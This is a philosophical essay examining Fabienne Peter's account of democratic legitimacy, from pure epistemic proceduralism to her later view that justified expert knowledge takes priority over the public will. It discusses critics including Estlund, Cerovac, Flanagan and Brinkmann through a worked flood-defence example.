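For questions unlike the bridge, Peter combines two of the forms of proceduralism she takes from Rawls. She is now an imperfect proceduralist about epistemic value. She still holds that accuracy is the only thing valuable for its own sake in inquiry, and that it sets an independent standard, as guilt and innocence do in a trial. But when peers cannot tell which belief is accurate, they cannot use that standard to judge how well they are inquiring, so good deliberation serves as a "proxy" for aiming at accurate beliefs. She remains a pure proceduralist about legitimacy. She argues that if nobody can say with authority which decision is correct, legitimacy cannot depend on correctness, so a decision is legitimate if and only if people made it through appropriate deliberation and voting.

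Suppose the country debates the minimum wage properly and votes for it. The result binds the citizen who expects heavy job losses, whether or not the majority is probably right. If further debate left everyone undecided about unemployment, they could still vote according to how much they feared job losses compared with low pay. Peter leaves open when and how to count votes in such cases.

This claim is narrower than Peter's 2008 view, which made no exception for questions that an expert could answer. On that view, a town that debated its bridge's stability fairly and then voted would have made a legitimate decision, even if it had overruled the engineer. In 2016 she thinks a democratic decision would most likely be illegitimate in such a case, and she calls deliberative democracy the "fallback solution" for problems on which nobody can rely on experts. Knowledge now determines which questions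 should be decided democratically, a step towards her 2023 theory.

Peter does not expect this to leave democracy with little to do. In a short article for general readers, Peter says that few democratic decisions will be like the bridge, because even experts disagree on many complex questions. But someone has to judge whether experts really disagree. A company that wanted to keep a safety rule in dispute could pay for studies that made the experts seem divided. Peter excludes disagreements that arise because one side will not consider the evidence, but citizens may find these hard to recognise. So we have to ask who decides whether experts reasonably disagree, just as we had to ask who decides whether critics have had a proper answer.

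### Accuracy by proxy

Describing deliberation as a proxy seems to make its value depend on outcomes again, because a proxy is useful only if it is a good guide to what it stands for. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has documented ways in which people move further from the truth by responding to one another's views. If a few doctors prescribe the wrong treatment, others may take this as evidence that it works and copy them, which makes the evidence look stronger to the next doctors. Juries tend to move towards one of the more extreme views their members held at the start.

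Peter replies that adjusting to other people's claims is not bad in itself, and that experts are subject to the same effects. Her three conditions also exclude some of the worst cases, since a juror who agrees to be liked is not responding to an argument. But the obvious reason for a theory of inquiry to exclude that juror, and not the friend who reconsiders her sum, is that conforming to be liked tends to lead people away from the truth. So accuracy helps determine what counts as good deliberation, even when nobody can use it to check the result.

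This is a difficulty for the combined view. In 2008 Peter refused to call Estlund's theory purely procedural because he used an independent standard to select the procedure. If her own conditions matter partly as proxies for accuracy, and legitimacy depends on meeting them, the same objection seems to apply to her. She says epistemic considerations influence the procedure without setting an independent standard for decisions, but Estlund could say something similar about any single decision.

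Peter's view still differs from Estlund's. Estlund requires the procedure to perform better than chance, so evidence that it did not would destroy its authority. Peter requires people to conduct themselves as good inquirers, which they can do even if they are often wrong. But if historians showed that well-conducted debates about wages had misled the public more often than not, Peter would have to say either that such debates still had epistemic value, which is hard to believe, or that they had been a poor proxy for accuracy, which would make their value depend on their results over time.

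John Min (2020) argues in *Two Concepts of the Epistemic Value of Public Deliberation* that both kinds of value matter to a law's legitimacy, but at different times. He holds that when a legislature enacts a law, its legitimacy depends mainly on whether citizens have exchanged reasons in public, and that over the long run it depends mainly on how the law turns out, judged by an independent standard. A minimum wage law would bind people at first because they had debated it properly, but its legitimacy would later depend mainly on its effect on unemployment. This fits the way people usually treat laws, but it abandons pure proceduralism about legitimacy. It also requires citizens to agree on how many lost jobs would outweigh a given rise in pay, which they cannot learn from the unemployment figures.

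## If fair procedure confers legitimacy, can excellent outcomes matter?

On Peter's early view, a decision's legitimacy depends on whether the procedure was fair, however good or bad the outcome. Outcomes can still make a decision better or more just, give people reasons to vote for it, suggest that a procedure was unfair, and justify deciding again. People also need some good outcomes, such as schooling, before they can take part as equals, and this is the hardest point to reconcile with the view that outcomes don't affect legitimacy.

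### A thousand lives or seven hundred

Suppose a coastal region has £100 million to protect people from the coming winter's storm surges. It can build a wall around the port, build shelters in the fishing villages, or divide the money. Each million spent on the wall saves ten lives. Engineers estimate that each million spent on shelters saves twelve, but the true figure is four.

Two groups draw up plans. In the closed process, officials meet the port's largest employers in private, invite nobody from the villages and decide to put all the money into the wall. In the open process, people from the port and the villages question the engineers, argue, and vote to divide the money equally. The open process meets Peter's conditions, since nobody there knows the true figure and so nobody is hiding it.

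| Plan | Port wall | Village shelters | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed plan | £100 million | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Open plan, as the engineers expect | £50 million | £50 million | 1,100 (500 + 600) |
| Open plan, in fact | £50 million | £50 million | 700 (500 + 200) |

In the autumn, the official who releases the money learns the true figure from a new study. The assembly cannot meet again before the storms to consider the study and revote, so she has to choose between the plans. Neither Estlund nor Peter discusses this case, so the verdicts below are what their theories seem to imply.

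| | Instrumentalism | Estlund's view | Peter's early view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the closed plan legitimate? | Yes, if deciding this way generally gives better results than any feasible alternative | No, because the villagers can reasonably object to a process that shut them out | No, because the process was unfair |
| Is the open plan legitimate? | Only if deciding this way generally gives the best results | Yes, if the open process generally does better than chance | Yes |
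| Which plan is more just? | The closed plan, if justice means saving the most lives | The same | The same |
| What does the official have most reason to do? | Carry out the closed plan, unless overriding the vote would do more harm in the long run | Carry out the open plan, unless that goes beyond the limits of its authority | Carry out the open plan, unless 300 lives outweigh its legitimacy |

An instrumentalist such as Arneson would not choose between open and closed meetings on the results of one winter. But he would prefer closed meetings if they usually did even slightly better and nothing else differed. An instrumentalist who cared only about lives would prefer the closed process even if it saved only 701 people and the open one saved 700.

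Estlund also considers the assembly's record over time. If the region drew one of three plans from a hat (everything for the port, an equal split, or everything for the villages), it would save 1,000, 700 or 400 people, an average of 700. The assembly did no better than the hat this time. One such failure does not matter to Estlund, but the assembly would lose its authority if it did no better year after year. The closed process would not gain that authority, because the villagers could still reasonably object to it. The region might then have no legitimate way of deciding until it found a better procedure. On Peter's view, the assembly would remain legitimate even with this record.

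The three theories need not disagree about justice, since all of them treat it as a separate question from whether this decision is legitimate. Villagers might dispute the assumption that justice means saving the most lives, because the closed plan leaves them with nothing. Peter would take that as a reason to include them in the deliberation. If everyone agrees that the closed plan is more just, she can agree too.

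The official's choice is the hardest part of the case. For Estlund, she is like the jailer who doubts a conviction. She should normally carry out the decision, but it is unclear whether 300 avoidable deaths put that decision beyond the limits of its authority. Under Peter's definition of legitimacy, the vote binds the official, but the definition does not rank that reason against all others. Destri (2020), in *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism*, allows that more fundamental reasons can sometimes defeat the legitimacy of a democratic decision altogether. A pure proceduralist can instead say that the vote stays legitimate and the official is justified in overriding it. Similarly, someone who breaks into a locked boathouse to rescue a swimmer may do the right thing, but the boat still belongs to its owner, who is owed an explanation and a new lock.

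This difference would matter if, for example, the closed plan included a tax on the villages to help pay for the port wall. If saving lives makes the plan legitimate, the villagers have to pay. If it only excuses the official for building the wall, they can refuse the tax, demand that she account for what she did, and insist on deciding the matter themselves in the spring.

The pure view still constrains officials, even if they can set legitimate decisions aside when enough is at stake. A critic might call it empty, and it would be if any improvement were enough, but an official who respects legitimacy will not override the vote to save one extra life. Peter does not say how many lives would justify an override. By 2023 her answer had changed for questions that experts can settle, because she had come to put well-established knowledge before the public will.

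### What outcomes can do on the pure view

Pure proceduralists deny that good outcomes make a decision binding, but they still let people argue about outcomes. At the assembly, residents would talk almost entirely about outcomes: how many people each plan would save, whose homes would flood, and whether a village can survive without its harbour. If an engineer had known the true figure and the chair had refused to let her present it, the process would have failed Longino's conditions and the vote would have lost its legitimacy. Silencing her would have been just as serious a fault if her figure had later proved wrong.

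A bad outcome can also be evidence that the procedure was unfair. Suppose that, of 100 decisions in regions like this one, 20 come from unfair procedures and 80 from fair ones. If the villages get nothing in 60% of the unfair cases and 10% of the fair ones, they get nothing in 12 unfair cases and 8 fair ones. Someone who knows only that the villages got nothing should therefore raise her estimate that the procedure was unfair from 20% to 60%. She should then check the minutes and the guest list. If she finds that the villagers had a full hearing and accepted the port's greater need, the result no longer counts against the decision.

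According to Cerovac's doctoral thesis, Peter's 2009 book makes the stronger claim that only unfair procedures lead to biased outcomes, because a fair one lets opponents of racism or sexism challenge the assumptions behind a proposal. If so, theorists would not need a separate test of outcomes. The philosopher José Luis Martí objects that a fair discussion could still be biased, because groups of like-minded people drift towards extremes, as juries do. Although Cerovac rejects Peter's theory, he defends her here. He points out that such groups rarely argue in public and that new or better arguments do not drive the shift, so the groups fail Longino's conditions.

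That answers Martí, but Peter's claim is still too strong. An assembly that answers every available critic can have a prejudice that nobody has yet noticed. Anyone who calls a result biased must already have some idea of what an unbiased result would look like. Peter can use that idea to treat an apparently biased result as a reason to look for a flaw in the procedure, but not as a flaw in itself. If she finds none, she has to accept that the decision is legitimate, however bad it looks. Defenders of mixed views will think that a bad result should sometimes be enough to make a decision illegitimate.

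Results can also give people grounds to reopen a decision. Peter argues that dissent, and collective action organised around it, can transform unjust arrangements. After the winter, residents will know how few people the shelters saved. Under Longino's uptake requirement, the assembly must respond to that evidence. If it refuses to look at the figures and votes for the same split again, its new decision lacks legitimacy. A policy that began legitimately can therefore become illegitimate if the people in charge ignore its bad results.

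This gives outcomes an important indirect influence, but it comes too late for the people who died in the first winter. When a decision is irreversible, a pure proceduralist can at most ask people to deliberate for longer beforehand. If their choice proves disastrous, she cannot call it illegitimate for that reason.

### The political egalitarian's dilemma

A fair procedure requires some outcomes to be in place first. A villager who cannot read the engineers' report, or who has to work on the evening of the assembly, does not take part as an equal. Peter's problem is that deciding what people need in order to take part is itself a political decision.

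Peter develops the problem in reply to Joshua Cohen, who thought deliberative democrats could reconcile fair procedure with acceptable results. She reconstructs his argument as follows.

1. Democratic procedures are necessary for legitimacy, but ordinary ones are not sufficient, because a majority can follow the rules and adopt a racist policy.
2. Deliberative procedures demand more. People must justify their proposals to one another, appeal to the common good, and have equal rights and equal opportunities for effective influence.
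3. These demands ensure that the results are acceptable to everyone. A racist policy fails, for example, because its supporters cannot justify it to the people it harms.
4. Deliberative procedures are therefore both necessary and sufficient for legitimacy.

Peter asks what equal opportunity for influence amounts to. She borrows two answers from a long philosophical debate about what a just society should make equal.

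John Rawls measures people's situations by primary goods, which are features of institutions and of citizens' positions in them. They include basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of public office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls holds that legitimacy requires equal basic liberties and roughly equal chances of influencing policy for citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated, whatever their class. Peter infers from this that everyone needs a minimum of all the primary goods. Rawls's stricter principles for distributing income are requirements of justice, not of legitimacy.

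Amartya Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He looks at functionings, the things a person can do or be, such as being well nourished or being able to read. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings she is free to choose from. Suppose the region gives every resident the same 40-page report, a bus ticket and three minutes to speak. A retired lawyer and a villager who left school at 12 then have the same resources but very different capabilities. Several deliberative democrats have adopted Sen's approach for this reason. Jack Knight and James Johnson list three capabilities that citizens need: forming authentic preferences, using cultural resources effectively, and exercising basic cognitive skills.

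Peter calls a criterion of political equality weak if it refers to all-purpose means, such as primary goods, and strong if it refers to people's ability to use them. A stronger criterion settles more questions before anyone deliberates.

| Question | Weak criterion (primary goods) | Strong criterion (capabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| May everyone vote, speak and stand for office? | Settled in advance | Settled in advance |
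| Should everyone have a minimum income? | Settled in advance | Settled in advance |
| What schooling do members of minorities need in order to be heard? | Mostly left to citizens | Settled in advance |
| Does a religious custom make it harder for some people to take part? | Left to citizens | Settled in advance |

Peter's dilemma is that both criteria can undermine legitimacy. Under the weak criterion, the villager can vote and speak for three minutes, but the lawyers decide what happens. Judgements then pass as legitimate because the people who would have contested them could not do so effectively. Cohen's procedures are therefore not sufficient for legitimacy, because nothing ensures that a racist or sexist proposal meets effective opposition.

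Under the strong criterion, the region must first make sure that the villager can argue on equal terms. Suppose it requires a school programme to achieve this. Members of a minority may think the programme teaches children to despise their own culture, but they will find it hard to say so, because the programme is now a precondition of debate rather than a topic for it. Measures against childhood poverty raise a similar problem. If officials assume that poor children grow up with weaker cognitive skills, they have already decided what these children need, and they may encourage employers to discriminate against them. Anyone who tries to help people form "authentic" preferences has to decide beforehand which preferences are authentic. A criterion meant to include marginalised people can therefore include them on terms set by dominant groups.

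Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson suggest treating all such conditions as provisional, so that citizens can revise them whenever they seem too weak or too strong. Peter agrees that this is the only plausible way to proceed, but she denies that it removes the threat to legitimacy. Legitimacy belongs to a particular decision made under particular conditions. If the assembly votes in March and concludes in June that the villagers needed more help to take part, improved rules for later votes will not make the March vote fair.

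She concludes that democrats must trade procedure off against substance, and that many now put too much weight on substance. She sees important reasons to prefer the weak criterion but admits that it does not answer Sen.

### Is fairness free of outcome standards?

Both criteria include judgements about who should have what, so fairness includes substantive standards. A minimum income is a condition of fair procedure, but it is also something people vote on. Peter can still deny that each decision needs an independent test, but she cannot claim that people could fully describe a fair procedure without taking a view on schooling, income or access to the media.

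The choice of criterion also determines how far Peter's theory differs from the mixed views she rejects. Dead people cannot take part in politics, and sick or frightened people find it hard to do so. A defender of the strong criterion could therefore count health and flood protection as preconditions of participation, and might then reject the open plan because 300 more people would drown under it. Almost any good outcome could become a precondition in this way, which would turn pure proceduralism into a mixed view. Peter's preference for the weak criterion prevents this, but it tolerates more inequality between the lawyer and the villager.

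Peter concludes, against Cohen, that deliberative procedures are not sufficient for legitimacy. This is in tension with her own theory, pure epistemic proceduralism, on which a politically and epistemically fair procedure is sufficient. The two claims are consistent if the difficulty lies in saying what counts as fair. But then no actual community can be sure that its procedure is fair, so calling a fair procedure sufficient gives citizens less assurance than it seems to.

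Destri helps Peter by pointing out that someone who rejects independent standards for outcomes can still accept other standards that are independent of actual procedures. Equality between citizens is one such standard, because people can use it to criticise how an existing assembly works without judging what it decides. She compares democracy to a wedding ring, which a couple values because of their love and not as a tool for producing it. She calls this position extrinsic proceduralism, since the value of democracy derives from values such as equality but does not depend on results.

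This distinction lets Peter explain how citizens could recognise an unfair procedure without first knowing which decisions are correct. It does not solve the political egalitarian's dilemma, because the region still has to spend money on schools and buses to make its procedures equal, and people will disagree about how much. Destri also warns that some values do not require democracy. Suppose everyone writes a law on paper, and an official draws one from a jar. Nobody rules over anyone else, yet few people would call the result democratic. Peter requires deliberation, which rules out this lottery, so the objection has less force against her view than against theories that appeal only to equality.

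### Should legitimacy depend on good results after all?

Cerovac thinks that Peter needs a standard for results, because without one she cannot say what it means to deliberate better. He compares her to a customer who asks a mechanic to improve her car without saying whether she wants it faster, safer or cheaper to run. Nobody can improve a way of deliberating, he argues, without knowing what it is for. The philosopher Cheryl Misak, whom he follows here, adds that people who judge their discussions only by their current standards of good discussion may confirm their prejudices.

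Peter can say that deliberation improves when it meets her conditions more fully, for example when the villagers get a hearing that they did not have before. We can recognise that improvement without counting lives. But Cerovac can ask why these are the right conditions. Suppose the assembly required everyone to speak in verse, and everyone were equally good at it. Nobody would have an unfair advantage, but objections would be harder to express and understand. Peter could reject the rule because residents owe one another clear answers. The more obvious complaint is about results, since residents would miss mistakes.

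Cerovac also rejects Peter's claim that correctness is too hard to determine to serve as a condition of legitimacy. Like Hannon, he would judge a procedure by its record on decisions that people eventually agree about, even if agreement takes decades. After the winter, the region's residents will be able to count the dead, but they may still disagree about how to weigh lives in the port against the survival of the villages. A newly created assembly also has no record. So Cerovac is right about some decisions, but his test works best where people already share most of their standards.

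Cerovac admits that his own position has a flaw. A theory that asks only for fairness and accuracy seems to make a "semiperfect coin" legitimate if it picks the correct option more often than democratic deliberation does, because everyone has the same influence over the coin, namely none. But he thinks that people facing a serious moral question, such as abortion, would still prefer a fair procedure with a good chance of being right to one that teaches them a lot but neglects whether the answer is right. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* likewise holds that democracy's legitimacy must rest partly on its epistemic advantages, and that Peter's view cannot meet the standard challenges to pure proceduralism.

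Suppose such a coin picks the closed plan nine times out of ten and the open plan once. It would save 970 people on average (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 700). Peter can let the region take the coin into account. If the assembly knew its record, a resident could cite it as evidence, and the others would owe her a response. They would probably follow the coin on most questions about flood defences. On the pure view, the coin's accuracy would give them an excellent reason to adopt the plan it picks, and their vote would make that plan binding. Cerovac's point still applies if the residents hear the evidence, answer it politely and vote against the coin anyway.

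Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, look for a middle position in which legitimacy depends on the epistemic quality of decisions as well as fairness, but not on any test of outcomes. They argue that Estlund's two requirements reduce to one because citizens cannot agree on which results are good, so his theory can show only that democracy promotes what reasonable people believe to be good. They also agree with Peter that Estlund undervalues lasting dissent, which they regard as the proper exercise of citizens' political agency.

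Like Peter's work from 2013, their alternative starts from citizens who recognise one another as epistemic peers and owe one another reasons. They add the criterion of robustness. A decision is robust if citizens have taken one another's claims seriously and as many as possible can accept it, perhaps for different reasons. Port residents might accept the open plan out of solidarity, and villagers because it protects them. The closed plan would not be robust, however many people it saved, because nobody answered the villagers' claims.

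Robustness depends on what citizens think, so Biale and Liveriero keep their promise to avoid an independent standard of correctness. But a decision can still fail the test of robustness after a fair vote, which makes their theory less purely procedural than Peter's. The test also fits uneasily with their praise of dissent, because a bland compromise will often win wider acceptance than a bold proposal that exposes a real conflict. They can reply that people who accept a decision may keep arguing against it. Still, a plan can be robust because everybody shares the engineers' mistake about the shelters.

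Biale and Liveriero concede that getting close to the best decision remains desirable, even though it does not ground legitimacy. They also admit that their model needs a minimally just society, since victims of injustice may dissent precisely because others do not treat them as peers. This requirement raises a version of Peter's dilemma, because someone has to decide how much justice is enough.

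### Can people vote fairly to stop deciding fairly?

If the region may follow an accurate coin, it might also choose to follow a ruler whose decisions are accurate. In *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, Flanagan argues that proceduralists cannot exclude this without also excluding ordinary parliaments. He imagines a bill on, say, the treatment of animals. A narrow majority of citizens opposes it. After long discussions with their constituents, a few legislators sincerely conclude that the public interest requires the bill, and their votes pass it. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, told his electors that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Flanagan thinks most people accept at least part of this, and so would allow that the legislators may have acted democratically.

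A proceduralist who defines political equality as equal influence over laws has to disagree, because the legislators had more influence than the citizens who opposed the bill. On this definition, representatives would be mere delegates. If she instead defines equality as an equal say over how the community decides, citizens may choose to give legislators the final word, but they may equally choose to give it to one person. A regularly elected monarch would then count as democratic. Flanagan thinks theorists who add a standard for good results avoid both conclusions. They can say that the legislators' better judgement sometimes justifies departing from public opinion, while equality still rules out a sole ruler.

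Flanagan mainly targets theorists who identify democracy with formal political equality, but Peter asks for more than that. On her view, legislators can legitimately pass the unpopular bill if they have heard their constituents, answered their objections and remained open to criticism. An elected monarch could in principle hold hearings too, but her office would give her the final word on every question, and under tempered equality that office would not count as knowledge. Members of a parliament also hold power because of their office, so they differ from her only in degree. The difference still matters, because several hundred legislators can bring different perspectives and criticise one another in public.

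A people could also use a perfectly fair procedure to abolish that procedure. Suppose that, after the bad winter, the region debates thoroughly and votes to put a commissioner in charge of all its affairs for life, because she would have saved the extra 300 people. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose model Flanagan uses, saw that such delegation could end in alienation, with the people unable to take their power back.

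Peter can answer that legitimacy belongs to particular decisions. The vote may have been fair, but the commissioner's later orders do not result from fair deliberation, so they do not bind anyone. This answer is right about the orders but has an odd implication for the vote. If the vote is legitimate, residents must accept the commissioner's rule, even though none of her orders binds them.

It would be more coherent to call the vote illegitimate because of its effect on later decisions. This is a test of content, so a strict pure proceduralist would have to amend the theory to adopt it. The amendment would be modest, because the test concerns only whether people will still be able to decide fairly, not whether they will decide well. The test also follows from Peter's argument about agency. The region's children will one day live under the commissioner, and this year's voters would fail to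 respect their agency by choosing for them permanently.

Votes rarely abolish fair procedure all at once. Suppose the assembly votes to close the ferry that brings the villagers to its meetings and to spend the £2 million saved on the port wall, which will save 20 lives. The villagers can still vote by post. Under a weak criterion of political equality, they remain equal citizens and the decision is legitimate. Under a strong criterion, the decision is illegitimate because they have lost an effective voice, but then somebody other than the assembly has decided what they need in order to be heard.

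## Why did Peter later put knowledge before the public will?

By 2016 Peter accepted that a town should not vote on whether a bridge will stand if its engineer can tell, but she treated such questions as exceptions within a theory about deliberation. By 2023 she held that if someone knows well enough what should be done, that knowledge makes a decision legitimate, and that the will of the citizens does so only where nobody knows.

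Rawls held that political decisions need some form of agreement among citizens. In the 2017 interview with Foisneau, Peter said it had bothered her that he never asked when agreement is the right test and when getting the answer right matters more. She thought this depended on what people are in a position to know. She also said that "democracies can get it badly wrong" and that it would be unwise to defend them no matter what.

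### Can knowledge entitle anyone to decide?

To put knowledge before the public will, Peter had to answer Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?" She addressed it in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019) through a dispute between Joseph Raz and Stephen Darwall.

Peter and Raz agree that an authority's instruction can replace the reasons people would otherwise weigh. If a police officer waves traffic onto a side road, for example, drivers should stop weighing up which road is quicker. Raz calls the reason her instruction gives them a pre-emptive reason. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority can issue such reasons if people do better by following it. Peter thinks this requires expertise. Suppose a flight attendant panics in an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone off the plane. Peter thinks he had no legitimate authority,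 because he did not know what he was doing.

Darwall thinks authority does not come from knowledge. Even if you would save best for retirement by obeying a financial expert as if she were in charge, she has no right to command you. He thinks authority requires the standing to hold people accountable, which comes from relationships in which people are accountable to one another. A government can have this standing because elections build mutual accountability into politics. Raz replied that expertise is not enough by itself but does count when combined with something else, such as people's need to coordinate. So the two disagree about whether expertise can be any part of the basis for authority.

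Peter sides with Raz on this. Darwall relies on the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf's argument that God's commands have authority over us only if we can hold ourselves accountable to them, since otherwise we merely obey out of fear. Peter replies that we also hold ourselves accountable to the truth. Someone who ignores readily available evidence can accept that she deserves blame for what she believes. Some truths are about what to do, so if she ought to believe that she should leave her house before the flood, she can also blame herself for staying.

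The second step separates authority from advice. If you remind me that it is my grandmother's birthday, you point out a reason to call her that I already had. A pedestrian who steps onto the road activates a driver's reason to stop, which was dormant until then. The philosopher David Enoch calls this triggering a reason. The retirement expert does not trigger a reason, but an instruction to keep left triggers the reason drivers have to coordinate on one side of the road. Peter concludes that expertise can ground authority when an expert's directive triggers a reason that people have independently of the expert.

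The road example is weaker than Peter needs, because either side of the road would do and the official who picks one does not need to know much. An evacuation is a better example, because residents need a single plan and a hydrologist knows which road will flood first. Her knowledge and their need to coordinate both contribute to her authority.

Peter denies, though, that legitimate decisions always require expertise. On abortion, climate change or social services, people can validly contest what the experts say. If expertise were necessary, every decision in these areas would be equally illegitimate, which she thinks is wrong. Two people in a dispute who do not know which of them is right can appoint an arbitrator and hold themselves to the result. She ends the chapter by calling for a theory of when each source of authority applies.

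### Will, fact and belief

She supplied it in a 2020 article, *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, and in a 2023 book with the same title. In both, she considers three answers to the question of what makes a decision legitimate.

| Ground of legitimacy | A decision is legitimate because | Peter's objection | Place in her theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public will | It responds properly to what citizens will | It allows arbitrary decisions | Second |
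| Normative facts (facts about what should be done) | It is in fact the right decision | Nobody may be able to tell | None |
| Justified belief | Someone has good enough grounds for thinking it right | Usually nobody does | First |

As Hollebrandse (2025) explains in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, the book links these answers to three senses of "ought" that Derek Parfit distinguished. Suppose a dam will burst tonight, every gauge shows it is sound, and a rumour has convinced the residents that it will burst next week. The residents ought to leave now given the facts, stay given the evidence, and start packing given what they believe.

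Some theories based on the public will require consent, as Locke's did. Others require reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, as Rawls's did, or a process in which everyone takes part as an equal. Peter's early theory seems to belong with the last group. She thinks Darwall offers the best argument for will-based theories in general. He says that people can be subject to an authority only if they can hold themselves accountable to its demands, and that they can do this only for demands they could see themselves validly making. Everyone must therefore have some authority to make demands, and a political decision has to do justice to everyone's judgements.

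Peter objects that basing legitimacy on the public will lets a community decide almost anything. Her example is the Trump administration's policy of separating small children from their families at the US border. She thinks it sufficiently clear that small children should stay with their families unless separation is for their own benefit. Yet if enough citizens willed the policy, it would seem to be legitimate under a will-based theory. Her early theory would have struggled with this case too, because it required fairness among members of the community, and the families were not members.

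A defender of the public will account can say that no reasonable citizen would support the policy. Peter replies that this correctly counts the decision as illegitimate, but for the wrong reason. In her view, the decision is illegitimate because it should not be made, and reasonable people do not always will what they should.

Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, suspects that this reply begs the question, because Peter assumes that facts about what should be done do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Constructivists think such facts arise from people's own commitments. If they are right, a theory based on facts becomes a theory based on wills. Prendergast adds that people who support bad policies are usually mistaken by their own standards. A parent who refuses a harmless vaccine normally cares about her child's health and has been misled about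 the vaccine. Only a very strange person could be fully informed, think consistently and still find no reason to vaccinate.

This may defend the public will as the source of normative facts, but it does not justify settling normative questions by vote. If a majority has misjudged its own deepest commitments, somebody has to be able to see that, and that person would have the kind of epistemic advantage that interests Peter. Her practical conclusion could therefore hold even if Prendergast is right about where normative facts come from.

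Peter rejects the fact-based theory of legitimacy, on which a decision is legitimate simply because it is right. She imagines that after the Brexit vote Parliament had blundered into revoking Article 50, the formal notice that Britain was leaving the European Union. Amid protests and confusion, nobody can say with authority whether the decision is right, but it happens to be. On the fact-based theory, the decision is legitimate. Peter objects that legitimacy is supposed to settle what to do, and a property nobody can detect cannot settle anything. She therefore requires that at least one citizen have access to whatever makes a decision legitimate.

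Matthias Brinkmann rejects this requirement. In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (2023), he describes a talented working-class student of colour whose tutors and classmates at an elite college treat him worse than others until he drops out. The dean sincerely believes this is just "tough love". Brinkmann argues that extreme injustice makes the exercise of power illegitimate, and that because such injustice can be hidden in this way, legitimacy can be hidden too. But his argument is against the idea that any observer of average ability could find out whether power is legitimate. Peter requires only that someone can find this out, and someone other than the dean might be able to.

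His other argument is harder for her to answer. People call a political order illegitimate to criticise it, as well as to decide what to do, and almost everyone around them may accept the order they are criticising. If a whole society cannot yet recognise an injustice, Peter has to accept that a decision enforcing it was legitimate at the time.

Hollebrandse raises the example of slavery, taken from Dorota Mokrosinska's 2024 review of the book in *Ethics*. In a society that took slavery for granted, nobody would have come forward as an authority for abolition. Hollebrandse infers that normative facts depend partly on public opinion. That does not follow, because slavery could have been wrong all along even if few people had grounds to say so. Peter could also reply that enslaved people had excellent grounds for objecting, and that a debate that left them out could not show that anyone knew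 slavery to be permissible.

The answer based on justified belief avoids the trouble with facts because people can examine one another's grounds for a belief. Peter counts Raz's theory as belief-based, along with theories that favour rule by experts and some that defend democracy as a way of finding the truth. She objects that what people know usually doesn't settle political questions, because either the evidence doesn't support a single answer or nobody can tell whose answer to trust.

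### Knowledge first, then votes

In her Epistemic Accountability Conception, Peter keeps both belief and will as grounds of legitimacy but ranks belief first. Someone has cognitive political authority if their epistemic advantage is strong enough to permit a binding decision. That authority then determines which decision is legitimate, and citizens should defer to it. If nobody has such authority, legitimacy depends on the public will. The ranking is strict, so a large majority cannot outweigh a real authority. Peter argues that theories with several unranked grounds, including Estlund's, are unstable because they leave open what to do when the grounds conflict.

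Cognitive political authority requires three things:

- **Evidence.** A robust body of evidence must support the answer, and it must be unified, or at least possible to unify.
- **Identification.** People must be able to tell who has the authority.
- **Competence.** The authority's knowledge must cover the question that the community has to decide.

The authority need not be a single person, so a committee, or perhaps one day an AI system, could be a candidate.

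Hollebrandse opens with a case that tests these conditions. During a pandemic, parliament unanimously asks the head of government to lift a lockdown, and most citizens agree. Leading epidemiologists warn that many vulnerable people will die. Suppose they expect 500 extra deaths, while keeping the lockdown would keep 200,000 children out of school for another month. Their evidence on deaths may be excellent, but the evidence on schooling comes from other researchers. The epidemiologists are also not experts on how to weigh deaths against lost schooling, so they probably fail the competence condition. If a vaccine were due in a week and waiting would do almost no harm, the weighing would be easy, and their knowledge might be enough to decide the matter.

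Identifying experts is also difficult. People who lack a specialist's knowledge cannot check it directly, so they have to rely on signs such as qualifications, a good track record and the agreement of other experts. Their own biases affect how they read those signs.

Peter therefore expects cognitive political authority to be rare and the public will to remain the usual ground of legitimacy. According to Hollebrandse, Peter's prime example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts agreed almost universally about what to do. But Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argue that the evidence was too poor to justify the far-reaching measures taken. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter says that philosophers must still ask whether an undemocratic decision could be legitimate when a threat is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic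 process is failing. She is not recommending strongmen, though, and told Foisneau that strong leaders are only as good as their decisions and probably "don't know what they are doing".

Where nobody has the authority to decide, she offers what she calls a negative epistemic argument for democracy:

1. If there is no cognitive political authority, no citizen is more authoritative than any other.
2. Citizens' judgements are then equally valid.
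3. Democracy is the best way to respect equally valid judgements.
4. Democratic decisions are therefore legitimate where there is no cognitive political authority.

The first step needs more support, because an economist may know more than her neighbour without knowing enough to decide for everyone. Peter could argue that small advantages in knowledge are hard to recognise and easy to fake, so a community that tried to give them extra weight would mostly reward people who look knowledgeable.

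### What people owe one another in debate

Deliberation has two tasks in the new theory. It tests claims against the evidence to show whether anyone has a uniquely justified answer. If nobody does, it prepares for the decision that citizens will make together. Peter says that deliberation does this only if people's contributions are valid, and she proposes four norms for them. A resident might contribute, for example, by arguing that a new sea wall would trap rainwater, so the town should build drains first.

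- The participation norm requires her to have standing to take part, for example by being old enough.
- The practical reasoning norm requires a good argument. If the wall would trap water, that must really be a reason to build the drains first.
- The epistemic norm requires her to be justified in believing her premises. They need not be true, because a truth requirement would exclude too many reasonable contributions.
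- The responsiveness norm is the one Peter had already proposed in 2020. If an engineer shows her tests in which the water drains away, she cannot simply repeat herself.

These norms limit democracy even where nobody has the authority to decide alone. Where somebody does have that authority, citizens must defer, accepting that person's contribution in place of their own judgement. Peter denies that deferring undermines citizens' authorship of their laws, because they are equal authors only when their judgements are equally valid, and on such a question they are not.

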